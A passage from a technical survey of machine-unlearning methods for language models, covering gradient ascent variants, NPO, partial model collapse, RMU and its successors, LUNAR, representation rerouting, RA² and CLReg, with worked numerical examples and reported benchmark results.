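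The coefficients always add up to −1, so the ascent outweighs the ordinary training at every setting, and a more negative rate strengthens both. The method therefore changes the direction of the update without limiting its size, and the results are consistent with this. With an OPT-2.7B model trained on Harry Potter, plain ascent raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16 to about 10⁷¹. The best smoothed version still raised it to about 670,000, which leaves the model unusable. On the BBC articles, smoothing raised the score on retained knowledge from 0 to 1.9, compared with 55 before unlearning. The choice of harmless texts affected the result on the 1 percent TOFU task with Llama-2-7B. Smoothing did not improve on plain ascent's forget quality of 0.007 when the texts came from the retain set, but it reached 0.27 when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

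Partial model collapse, from Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues' *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), takes its replacement answers from the model itself. Training a model on its own output makes that output less varied, and the method triggers this loss of variety only for the questions in the forget set. At each step, the current model writes several answers to a question such as "What is Carmen Montenegro's genre?". The method gives each answer a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher the less the answer overlaps with the original model's. It then picks one answer, favouring high rewards, and trains on it with ordinary gradient descent, alongside a cross-entropy retain term.

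Suppose, for example, that the model answers "historical fiction" 80 percent of the time and "romance" 20 percent of the time. It writes two answers per round, and we train on "romance" whenever it appears. "Historical fiction" is then chosen only when both answers are "historical fiction", which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. If the model learns this new distribution exactly, the share drops to 41 percent in the next round, then to 17, 3 and 0.1 percent. From a starting share of 99 percent, it would take nine rounds to get below 1 percent. From exactly 100 percent, the share would never fall, because there would be no other answer to reinforce. Scholten and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect fitting, the expected reward rises to its maximum if the original model gives any probability to answers with the maximum reward.

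Because the method trains by gradient descent, its updates shrink once the model regularly gives the new answers. It also never needs the true answer, which helps when the private data is no longer available. Scholten and colleagues compared it with six other methods, including NPO and SimNPO, on the 10 percent TOFU task, trying 100 settings for each method. It gave the best trade-off between removing the answers and preserving the model's other abilities on Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 12B, though the Gemma comparison left out NPO because of its computational demands.

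The unlearning score measured only word overlap with the true answers, so it ignores whether the model resembles a retrained one and doesn't penalize nonsense. The reward has the same gap. Depending on the run, the unlearned models drifted toward invented facts, polite statements that no information was available, or gibberish. Utility also dropped considerably when the answers collapsed, then recovered, so stopping training at the wrong time would leave a damaged model. Generating fresh answers throughout training also takes extra compute.

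The same paper contains some of the best evidence that lowering token probabilities has effects outside the forget set. Scholten and colleagues measured the probability of words from the TOFU answers in ordinary Wikipedia passages. After NPO, it was on average 12 percentage points lower than in a model that had never seen the forget set, and many tokens fell from near certainty to near zero. After partial model collapse, the differences were small and centred on zero. NPO also made some true answers suspiciously unlikely, so in multiple-choice versions of the forgotten questions, the least likely option was often the correct one.

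### Limiting how far the weights can move

Another approach leaves the ascent loss alone and restricts what it can do to the weights. Garg and colleagues train adapters, which normally add the product of two small matrices *A* and *B* to a frozen weight matrix *W*₀. They pass every entry of that product through a bounded function φ:

$$W = W_0 + \varphi(AB^{\top}).$$

When φ is the hyperbolic tangent, no weight can move by more than 1, and the gradient shrinks as an entry approaches that limit. A sine has the same bounds but oscillates between them, so continued growth in *A* and *B* does not keep moving the weight in one direction. The bound has to apply to the adapter, because applying a sine to the full weights would destroy what the model had learned. Garg and colleagues apply the bound only in the feedforward layers, where they had found the strongest growth.

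On the 10 percent TOFU task with Phi-1.5, gradient difference with ordinary adapters had a forget quality near zero and reduced utility from 0.52 to 0.28. With sine adapters, forget quality was 0.94 and utility did not fall. With hyperbolic tangent adapters, forget quality was 0.34 and utility was 0.49. The difference between the two bounded functions suggests that the bound alone doesn't explain the result. A limit of 1 is also loose for weights that are usually much smaller. A bound isn't necessary either, since in the same comparison a method that trains the model toward evenly spread predictions on the forget set reached a forget quality of 0.79 with ordinary adapters, also without losing utility. On the BBC articles, the sine adapters kept a retained-knowledge score of 42, compared with 55 for the original model.

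Model extrapolation (MOX), from *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoids ascent during training altogether. It first trains the model to memorize the unwanted text even better, using ordinary descent and a KL term on the retain set. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{memorize}}).$$

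If a weight was 1.00 originally and 1.02 after memorization, α = 4 sets it to 0.92. For a single plain gradient step without the KL term, this is identical to an ascent step α times as long. Over a longer run the methods differ, because descent slows down as the model memorizes the text, which limits the distance between the two sets of weights. The developer then chooses α to set how far the weights move in the opposite direction. Trying another value takes about a second for a 7-billion-parameter model because it only requires arithmetic on the weights.

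The paper proves that descent converges without collapse, but that proof covers the model that memorizes. The extrapolated model is sound only if the network responds almost linearly over the whole distance, since a change that barely affects the retain set in one direction will then barely affect it in the other. The results suggest that the response is close enough to linear over moderate distances. At α = 4 on the BBC articles, the score on questions about the forget set fell from 63.9 to 1.6, while the retain score fell only from 55.2 to 54.9. At α = 8 the retain score dropped to 49.5. A forget score of 1.6 is excellent if the goal is erasure, but it is far below the 33.1 that a retrained model would score. On TOFU, the best version of MOX had a forget quality of 0.07, barely above the threshold.

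### What a retain term can and cannot do

Nearly all of these methods perform best with a retain term, which sometimes improves forgetting too. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight in NPO from 0 to 2 on the 10 percent task, both forget quality and utility improved. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the resulting model resembles a retrained one. Raising the weight further, to 5, lowered forget quality.

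However, a KL retain term, like a cross-entropy one, counteracts damage only after it has begun. The size of its gradient on a retained token's logit equals the difference between the token's current and original probability. Suppose a retained token and a forgotten one depend on exactly the same weights. Once the second token is forgotten, plain ascent still has a gradient of almost 1 on its logit. At λ = 1, the retain term can't cancel that until the retained token has lost nearly all its probability. At λ = 10, it could do so after a loss of about 10 percentage points, but it would then also oppose much of the forgetting. If NPO has reduced the ascent gradient to 0.02, a loss of 2 points is enough even at λ = 1. This calculation suggests why retain terms work more reliably with NPO than with plain ascent.

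The experiments in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* fit this account. With plain ascent and a KL retain term, Llama-2-7B kept a utility of 0.54 when trained to forget 1 percent of the authors, but its utility fell to zero at 5 and 10 percent. The paper found KL more effective than cross-entropy at protecting other knowledge. It also concluded that even its own weighted losses need a retain term in practice.

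In the SemEval-2025 Task 4 competition, teams had to remove sensitive content from models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combined gradient ascent with a KL retain term on the smaller model, which forgot the content effectively but lost utility. Kulkarni, Goharian and Frieder (2025), in *GUIR at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used the same two terms, added a third loss and tuned the weights adaptively. They report a good balance and better results than the organizers' baselines, so the combination doesn't always fail, though the third loss may have contributed. The second-placed team of 26, described in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), merged two separately unlearned models into a more balanced one. According to the organizers' summary, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), most systems struggled to remove the information completely without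 losing utility.

A retain term's protection is limited to the examples it includes, even with better tuning, and developers may have no suitable examples. Pang and colleagues note that identifying a good retain set is often infeasible, which is one reason they generate harmless texts instead.

### Is slower divergence enough?

The main objection to NPO and its relatives is that they still perform ascent. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* argues that no reweighting of the losses removes the harm ascent does to stability and utility. NPO's logarithmic divergence also has no upper limit, so NPO would eventually move a model as far from its starting point as plain ascent does.

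Training runs are finite, and if the drift is logarithmic, running one twice as long as necessary adds only a fixed amount of drift. The exact stopping point therefore matters much less. A simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 2,000 plain gradient steps provides some support for this. With a retain term, NPO's distance from the retrained model on the retain set rose slowly and then levelled off, while the distance for ascent kept growing.

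This reply is weaker for language models because AdamW divides their gradients by a running average of recent gradient size. If NPO's weights all fade gradually and there is no other loss, this division undoes much of the fading, and the steps stay large. If there is a retain term, its gradient keeps the average up, so the forget term contributes less to each step as its weights fade. NPO's protection may therefore depend on the retain term more than the theorem suggests.

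In the scores that Pang and colleagues list for the BBC articles, NPO without a retain term got 0 on questions about the retain set, the same as plain ascent, although *LLM Ghostbusters* credits NPO with scaling unlearning to realistic amounts of data without collapse. Adding a retain term raised the retain-set score to 40.5, but the model still scored 54.6 on questions about the forget set, far above the retrained model's 33.1.

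## Representation misdirection: unlearning by moving activations

Gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods compute the forget loss from the model's output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark in 2024, computes it from activations partway through the model. It trains the model to produce the same arbitrary vector for every token of the forget set, so that the later layers receive no useful information. Because that vector is a fixed target, the forget loss stops changing the activations once they match it.

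### The algorithm

The developer chooses a layer ℓ and draws a vector *u*, with one random number between 0 and 1 for each entry of an activation. After rescaling *u* to length 1, the developer multiplies it by a coefficient *c*. The result, *cu*, is the target for the whole run. The forget loss is the average squared distance from the target,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{forget set}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\,\in\,x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right],$$

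where *h*(*t*) is the activation of token *t* at layer ℓ and *L* is the number of tokens in the text. The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the activation that a frozen copy of the original model computes for the same token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{retain set}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\,\in\,x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{original}}(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

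Training minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. It changes only the feedforward weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ, which saves memory. Li and colleagues unlearn biology and cybersecurity together by alternating between updates on the two subjects.

Their retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also gathered harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. They attribute this to the risk that similar text would reteach the model some of the unwanted knowledge.

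They chose the remaining settings by search:

| Model | Layer ℓ | Coefficient *c* | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

Zephyr and Mixtral use the same layer, but their values of *c* differ by a factor of 46, and the method provides no way to predict the right value.

The random vector replaced the one in an earlier version called CUT, which moved activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and that a random vector of the same length did equally well.

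### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation has only two entries, (3, 1), and the target is (6, 8), which is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) multiplied by *c* = 10. The squared distance is 3² + 7² = 58. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_h \lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 = 2\,(h - c\,u) = (-6, -14).$$

A descent step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of this, so the activation moves to (3.6, 2.4) and the loss falls to 37.1. Repeating the step gives these values:

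| Steps taken | Activation | Loss | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, 1.00) | 58.0 | 15.2 |
| 1 | (3.60, 2.40) | 37.1 | 12.2 |
| 2 | (4.08, 3.52) | 23.8 | 9.7 |
| 5 | (5.02, 5.71) | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | (5.68, 7.25) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | (5.97, 7.92) | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Each step moves the activation a fifth of the remaining distance to the target, so the pull is strongest at the start and weakens as the activation gets closer. In gradient ascent, by contrast, the push grows as the model forgets. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives the same expression for RMU's gradient, up to a constant factor.

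The example moves the activation directly, but real training can move it only by changing weights.

### The case that this avoids collapse

The argument for RMU starts with its loss, which has a minimum of zero at a known point. Because the target never changes, all updates on the forget set work toward the same result. The loss acts on a single layer, and training leaves later layers unchanged. The retain term compares activations in the same layer where the forget term moves them, so it can directly oppose unwanted movement.

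Together, these features give a guarantee that gradient ascent lacks. The retain loss starts at exactly zero, because the model and its frozen copy are identical. If the total loss at the end of training is no higher than at the start, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}^{\text{end}} \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}^{\text{start}}}{\alpha}.$$

If the original activations are short compared with *c*, the forget loss starts at about *c*². With Mixtral's settings, the retain loss can then be at most 300² / 1,600, or about 56, which means a typical shift of 7.5 per activation. For Yi, the limit is a shift of about 16. Gradient difference has no such limit, because its forget loss can fall indefinitely.

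The layers after ℓ are unchanged, and they depend on earlier layers only through the activations at layer ℓ. So if those activations stay exactly the same for some text, the model's output for that text also stays the same.

This is a good argument that RMU won't drift forever, but it doesn't show that the damage will be small. The limit applies only to the average over the retain set, and a shift of 7.5 could be trivial or serious, depending on how large the activations normally are and how strongly the later layers respond.

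### When activations don't reach the target

The pull toward the target fades only if the activations get close to it. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that the problem came from a target that was too near, although a very distant one seems the more obvious risk.

When RMU was applied to Zephyr-7B at each layer from the third to the last, with *c* fixed at 6.5, it unlearned effectively at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations on the forget set started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they started out longer than 6.5 and stayed the same length, and the forget loss did not converge.

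The loss alone can't explain this, since minimizing a squared distance can shorten activations as well as lengthen them. One possible reason is that each layer adds its output to the vector it receives from earlier layers. A layer can lengthen all the activations by adding the same large vector to each, but to bring them to a short target, it has to cancel what the earlier layers contributed, which is different for every token.

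Gradient ascent destroys a model by failing to converge. In these runs, RMU's failure to converge mostly meant that it didn't unlearn.

Dang and colleagues also added a fixed noise vector to an activation and measured the relative change in later layers. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the response weakened with depth, so unlearning at a later layer should need a larger *c*. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports coefficients consistent with this for a related method on Zephyr-7B, with 14 at layer 7, 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30.

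A larger *c* also aligns the activations more closely with *u*. At layer 7, Dang and colleagues tried *c* values of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the cosine between the activations and *u* was mostly near 1 at 5 and 10. Their derivation applies only loosely to RMU, because it solves for the best *c*, whereas RMU's developer fixes *c* before training. A simpler explanation is that training leaves some error. If an activation misses the target by a distance of 1 perpendicular to *u*, its cosine with *u* is 0.71 when *c* is 1 and 0.995 when *c* is 10.

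The price of a large *c* is general ability. Dang and colleagues found that raising it reduced WMDP accuracy faster but also caused a significant drop on MMLU. This is what we should expect if training moves other text along with the forget set. Suppose that retain-set activations move a fraction *k* as far as forget-set activations do, in a simple model where both move in a straight line. The total loss is then lowest when the forget-set activations have covered this share of the distance to the target:

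$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha k^2}.$$

With α = 1,200, as for Zephyr, the share is 89 percent if *k* is 1 percent, but only 8 percent if *k* is 10 percent. RMU therefore works only if the model can change its activations on the forget set almost independently of those on the retain set. The share doesn't depend on *c*, but if a larger *c* puts the target ten times as far away, the activations on the retain set also move ten times as far.

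### Adaptive RMU

To avoid choosing a separate *c* for each layer, Dang and colleagues set it from the length of the original activation. Their forget loss for a text *x* is

$$\lVert h_\theta(x) - \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert\,u \rVert^2,$$

where *h*(*x*) is the average activation over the tokens of *x*. They used β = 5 in their main results, so the target is always five times as long as the original activation. An activation of (3, 1) has a length of 3.2 and gets a target of length 15.8. One of (30, 10) gets a target of length 158, whereas RMU with *c* = 10 would try to shrink it.

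The developer still has to find β by trial and error, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge, but no longer has to search for a new *c* at every layer. The target is also no longer the same for all forget-set text. Its direction is fixed, but its length carries a little information about the input.

Across layers 11 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU reduced accuracy by 15.6 percent more than RMU on WMDP's biology questions and by 9.6 percent more on its cybersecurity questions. That comparison kept RMU's *c* at 6.5 in layers where that value was already known to be too small. A larger *c* in those layers would have made the comparison fairer.

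The two methods are closer at layer 7, where RMU works well. Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy to 23.7 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for RMU. But it also reduced MMLU accuracy more, from 58.1 to 55.0 percent, while RMU reduced it to 56.8 percent. Some of the extra forgetting may come from changing the activations more strongly. The more useful result is the method's rule that the target vector should have a larger norm than the activations it replaces.

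### What later layers do with the target

RMU specifies where forget-set activations should go, but not what the model should then write. Dang and colleagues analyse the case in which unlearning has succeeded, so that every token of the forget set has the activation *cu* + ε, where ε is a small random error. Let *g* stand for the later layers, *J* for the derivative of *g* at *cu*, and *W* for the output layer. The logits are then approximately

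$$W\,g(c\,u) \;+\; W J\,\varepsilon .$$

The first term is the same for every token of every forget-set text. Only the second term varies, and it comes from the error remaining after training. The model's predictions therefore no longer depend usefully on the question. If ε follows a normal distribution, the logits do too.

Dang and colleagues conclude that RMU lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates, which leads to wrong or meaningless answers. To test this, they gave Zephyr-7B the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and recorded the highest logit at each of 30 generated tokens. After RMU, these values were lower and formed a narrower, roughly normal distribution.

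The observation fits the theory, but it measures confidence indirectly. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0. The formula also allows high confidence, since the model would confidently repeat one token if the fixed term strongly favoured it. The analysis does explain why the answers stop depending on the question.

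They also suggest that a larger *c* makes the logits more random, because the variance of *cu* grows with *c*². But that variance is across repeated draws of *u*, and each unlearned model has only one *u*.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* similarly reports that RMU floods the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) with "junk" when the prompt is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. This incoherence isn't collapse as long as it stays confined to hazardous prompts.

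### Other text uses the same weights

RMU changes far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning does, but every text the model reads passes through those weights. The RMU implementation in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) chooses the target layer separately from the weights to update. It keeps the target at one layer and lets gradients flow back to a chosen set of earlier layers. This gives some control over how widely the changes spread, but it doesn't give the forget set its own weights.

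In the earlier two-weight model, the question to forget has the input (1, 0), the near-target question has (0.8, 0.6) and the unrelated question has (0, 1). Suppose a layer computes each activation by multiplying the input by a table of weights. Training moves the first question's activation from (3, 1) to (6, 8), a shift of (3, 7). The same change in the weights shifts the near-target activation by 80 percent as much, or (2.4, 5.6), and leaves the unrelated one unchanged.

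The overlap is the same as under gradient ascent, but the shift stops once the forgotten question's activations reach their target. RMU therefore limits this kind of damage but doesn't prevent it.

A retain set of only unrelated questions wouldn't help, because their activations haven't moved. Wikitext is roughly this kind of retain set for specialized virology, and Li and colleagues found that RMU harmed performance on ordinary virology and computer security. Adding the near-target question to the retain set would protect it in this example, but the unrelated question would then have to shift by (−4, −9.3). A real layer has thousands of dimensions and so much more freedom to separate its inputs, but there is also far more text to protect.

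Another weakness of the retain term is that it penalizes shifts of the same size equally in every direction, although later layers may respond strongly to a shift in one direction and not at all to a shift in another. Dang and colleagues' noise measurements suggest that this matters most in early layers, where RMU usually operates and where a small disturbance has the largest effect.

### Side behaviours

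Even if any long vector suppresses the forget set equally well, the choice of direction could have other effects. *Beyond forgetting* tested this by replacing the random vector with one associated with a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. To find that vector, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate activations from two groups of prompts, for example true and false answers, and used the classifier's weights as the direction.

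Their main method, representational addition, differs slightly from RMU. The target is the original activation plus *c* times the concept vector, instead of the vector alone. The forget set still consists of hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts, and the retain set is still Wikitext. They then tested the unlearned models on tasks unrelated to either subject:

| Model and task | Before unlearning | Random vector | Concept vector |
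|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B: questions that invite common misconceptions, answered correctly | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3-8B: harmless instructions refused | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B: negative film-review sentences recognized as negative | 82.5% | 77.1% | 43.9% |
| Zephyr-7B: capital named when the prompt gives only a country | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: school mathematics problems solved without worked examples | 10.1% | 6.8% | 47.2% |

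Zephyr already named 91.5 percent of the capitals when the prompt asked for a capital, so the vector had part of the same effect as that instruction. The gain on capitals therefore doesn't mean the model learned geography. The improvement in mathematics came with a drop in Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 71.8 to 58.7 percent, and Qwen still answered 41.6 percent of the WMDP questions correctly.

None of the tasks in the table belongs to the forget set. If training had changed the activations only on hazardous text, the vector could not have affected the answers to these prompts, so the results are direct evidence that the change spreads to other inputs. MMLU scores may barely reflect this spread. The Llama model that refused every harmless instruction in the test still scored 62.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 63.8 before unlearning.

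The effect seen with representational addition also appeared with RMU itself, but it was weaker. On the questions about misconceptions, RMU with the truth vector raised Zephyr's accuracy only from 39.0 to 39.5 percent, and Mistral-7B's from 28.2 to 31.2 percent. With random vectors, their accuracies were 37.4 and 29.8 percent, respectively. All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

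Side behaviours can be useful. A language model judge often preferred the grammar of answers to WMDP questions from models unlearned with a concept vector rather than a random one, but the concept-vector models wrote worse answers to MMLU questions. Someone could also misuse the method by choosing a vector that makes a model less truthful and then presenting the model as safely unlearned.

### How random is the direction?

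*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU's random vector for offering no control over meaning. A natural defence is that a random vector has no particular meaning, and *Beyond forgetting* supplies a proof that partly supports this. If *u* is equally likely to point in any direction in *d* dimensions, its cosine with a given concept vector lies between −ε and ε with probability at least

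$$1 - 2\,e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Zephyr's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine is within 0.05 of zero with a probability of at least 98.8 percent.

However, a small cosine doesn't guarantee a small effect, because RMU multiplies the vector by *c*. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 1/64. The target's component along the concept is therefore about 0.1 when *c* = 6.5 and about 4.7 when *c* = 300. The proof also covers only one concept at a time, while a model represents many.

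RMU draws the entries of its vector from between 0 and 1, which also differs from what the proof assumes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors drawn this way have a cosine of about 0.75, whereas two drawn evenly from all directions would have a cosine near zero. Different random seeds therefore give RMU rather similar targets, so running it several times is a weaker test of whether the direction matters than it appears.

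The vector is also drawn only once and stays fixed during training. Drawing a new one at every step of representational addition barely changed Zephyr's WMDP accuracy, which fell from 54.4 to 53.1 percent. With a fixed vector, it fell to 26.5 percent. This makes sense if the random vectors point evenly in all directions, because they then average to zero and the average target is the original activation.

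Unlearning with a fixed random vector can have large side effects. In one run on Mistral-7B, the share of positive film-review sentences the model labelled correctly fell from 89.8 percent to 6.1 percent after unlearning, and 93.2 percent of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". In a separate run on negative sentences, only 0.5 percent of the answers were invalid after unlearning with a random vector. Developers therefore still have to measure how the model responds to a randomly chosen direction, on ordinary tasks as well as on the forget set.

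## Choosing where activations go and which parts of the model change

RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set toward a fixed random target, at a layer the developer finds by trial and error. The fixed target prevents runaway ascent, but because it is random, it can disturb unrelated tasks, and the changed weights still process retained text. Later methods choose the target deliberately or limit which features, layers or directions training can change.

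### LUNAR: toward the activations of an unanswerable question

Before unlearning, a model already declines some prompts, such as harmful requests or questions about people who don't exist. LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), uses this behavior by moving forget-set activations toward a region from which the later layers already produce a fluent statement that the model can't answer.

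Let *a*(*x*) be the output of the feedforward block at a chosen layer. LUNAR first computes the average difference between declined prompts and forget-set questions in the original model:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{declined prompts}}\left[a_{\text{original}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{forget set}}\left[a_{\text{original}}(x)\right].$$

Training then shifts every forget-set activation by *c* times this difference and keeps retain-set activations where they were. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, give the loss as

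$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert a_\theta(x) - a_{\text{original}}(x) - c\,r\rVert + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert a_\theta(x) - a_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert .$$

Suppose the forget-set activations average (3, 1) and those of the declined prompts average (1, 4), so *r* is (−2, 3). With *c* = 2, a question with activation (4, 1) gets the target (0, 7), and one with activation (2, 1) gets (−2, 7). The targets are as far apart as the original activations, whereas RMU would send both questions to the same point. Because LUNAR preserves the differences between questions, it relies on the later layers to produce a refusal across the whole target region.

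Training changes only one matrix *W*, the last one in the chosen feedforward block. Nothing before *W* changes, so its input for a given text stays the same, and *a*(*x*) is just *W* times that input. Each term of the loss is then the length of a vector that depends linearly on *W*, so the loss has no poor local minima and can't fall below zero. LUNAR thus removes the endless drift of gradient ascent and makes unlearning nearly a regression problem. Shen and colleagues report that training a single matrix also makes the method 20 times as efficient.

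LUNAR does less to address overlap between forgotten and retained knowledge. If a near-target question gives the matrix *W* almost the same input as a forgotten one, only large changes to *W* can separate their outputs. The model may then start declining both questions, much as the refusal direction in *Beyond forgetting* made a model refuse harmless instructions.

Declining is also the wrong behaviour if the goal is to match a retrained model. Kim and colleagues asked several TOFU models for the name of a geology author born in Karachi. The retrained model confidently gave a wrong name, while the LUNAR model answered that the name was not provided. That would be a good answer for hazardous knowledge, but after a privacy request it could reveal that something had been removed.

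### Representation rerouting: a right angle to the old activation

An earlier proposal left the destination almost open. In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, a method for interrupting harmful output inside the model. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, place it in the same family as RMU, with an orthogonal subspace as the destination instead of a random vector. The forget loss for representation rerouting, as the technique is known, is

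$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x),\, h_{\text{original}}(x))\big)\right].$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activation points the same way as the old one and 0 when the two are at right angles. Past a right angle, the cosine is negative but the loss stays at zero, so this loss, unlike gradient ascent, stops pushing the two activations apart.

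For an old activation of (3, 1), the new activations (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−10, 30) all have a loss of zero because they are at right angles to it. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the directions at right angles to the old activation fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. The loss doesn't determine which of these directions the new activation takes or how long it is. Its effect on later layers is as hard to predict as that of RMU's random vector. A retain term is needed to protect the model's behavior on other text.

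### RA²: toward nearby retained activations

A poor destination for the activations does the most harm when a legitimate question resembles the forget set. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe an RMU model that could name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When they added a preface about a biosecurity review, the model answered the same question with "This is a saaaa". The preface presumably moved the activations partway toward the random vector, to a point where later layers could no longer use them.

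RA² (retain-anchored attraction) instead moves each forget-set activation toward activations the model produces on ordinary text. Ling and colleagues collect Zephyr-7B's layer 7 activations on Wikipedia text and choose 5,000 of them as anchors. They use farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, so that the anchors cover a wide range of text.

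For each token of the forget set, the method finds the three anchors closest in direction and gives anchor *r*ⱼ the weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{-d_j/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d_i/\tau}}, \qquad d_j = 1 - \cos(h, r_j),$$

where the sum covers those three anchors and τ is a temperature that Ling and colleagues set to 1. The forget loss is the weighted average distance,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attract}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\sum_j \alpha_j\,\big(1-\cos(h_\theta, r_j)\big)\Big].$$

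If the three cosines are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the weights are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so at this temperature the destination is close to a plain average of the three nearest anchors. A retain term one layer higher holds activations on ordinary text to their original values. To track the model's changes during training, an anchor moves a tenth of the way toward the average of the activations assigned to it after each batch of retain text.

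The cosine can't exceed 1, so this loss has a floor and avoids runaway ascent. Its main purpose, though, is to limit the damage to harmless questions that share some features with the forget set. Their activations will still move, but toward a region that the later layers can process.

Ling and colleagues support this with a short derivation. Let *D* be the distance from an activation to the region that nearby retained activations occupy, and let δ be the distance from the chosen destination to that region. If the activation moves a fraction γ of the way to its destination, its new distance is at most

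$$(1-\gamma)\,D + \gamma\,\delta .$$

With *D* = 10, δ = 1 and γ = 0.2, the new distance is at most 8.2. This bound covers one step that moves the activation directly, but real training moves the activation by changing shared weights, which can push it sideways, out of the region.

A comparison on Zephyr is a better test, and it gives good evidence that where the activations go matters in itself. When Ling and colleagues reversed the sign of the forget loss, so that activations moved away from the anchors, the model forgot just as much about biology and did equally well on ordinary MMLU questions. But when each MMLU question followed a hazardous one, its accuracy was 24 percent, compared with 43 percent for the normal version. Both losses are bounded, so a loss that grows without limit can't explain the difference.

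However, choosing a sensible destination for the activations isn't enough. Without the retain term, MMLU accuracy fell to 27 percent, close to guessing. The anchors protect other text only indirectly, because the attraction loss doesn't prevent weight changes that also affect that text.

### CLReg: separating activations before ascent can mix them

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, do almost the opposite of RA². Their method, CLReg, pushes the activations of forgotten and retained texts apart. It is an extra loss that a developer adds to an existing unlearning method:

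$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}},$$

where the base loss contains the existing method's own forget and retain terms.

CLReg represents each text by the average of its token activations in a late layer. It makes two versions of every forget-set text, usually the original and a paraphrase, and applies a different amount of dropout to each, which means setting some entries to zero at random. Call the two averages *z* and *z*⁺, and let *z*⁻ be the average for a retained text. The loss for this triple is

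$$-2\tau\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos(z, z^{+}) - \cos(z, z^{-})}{\tau}\right).$$

The loss falls as the two versions of the forgotten text become more alike and as the forgotten text becomes less like the retained one. Tang and Khanna compare every forgotten text with 32 retained texts at a time, and the most similar ones have the most influence. If τ is 0.1 and *z* has a cosine of 0.9 with its own paraphrase, a retained text that also has a cosine of 0.9 with *z* pushes about four times as hard as one with a cosine of 0.7.

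Separating the activations should help because the overlap between two tokens' gradients in the output layer is proportional to the inner product of their activations. If the cosine between the activations drops from 0.7 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, an ascent step on one token disturbs the other less than a third as much. CLReg therefore addresses damage from overlap, but it doesn't prevent runaway ascent, because the ascent loss is still unbounded when CLReg is added to gradient difference.

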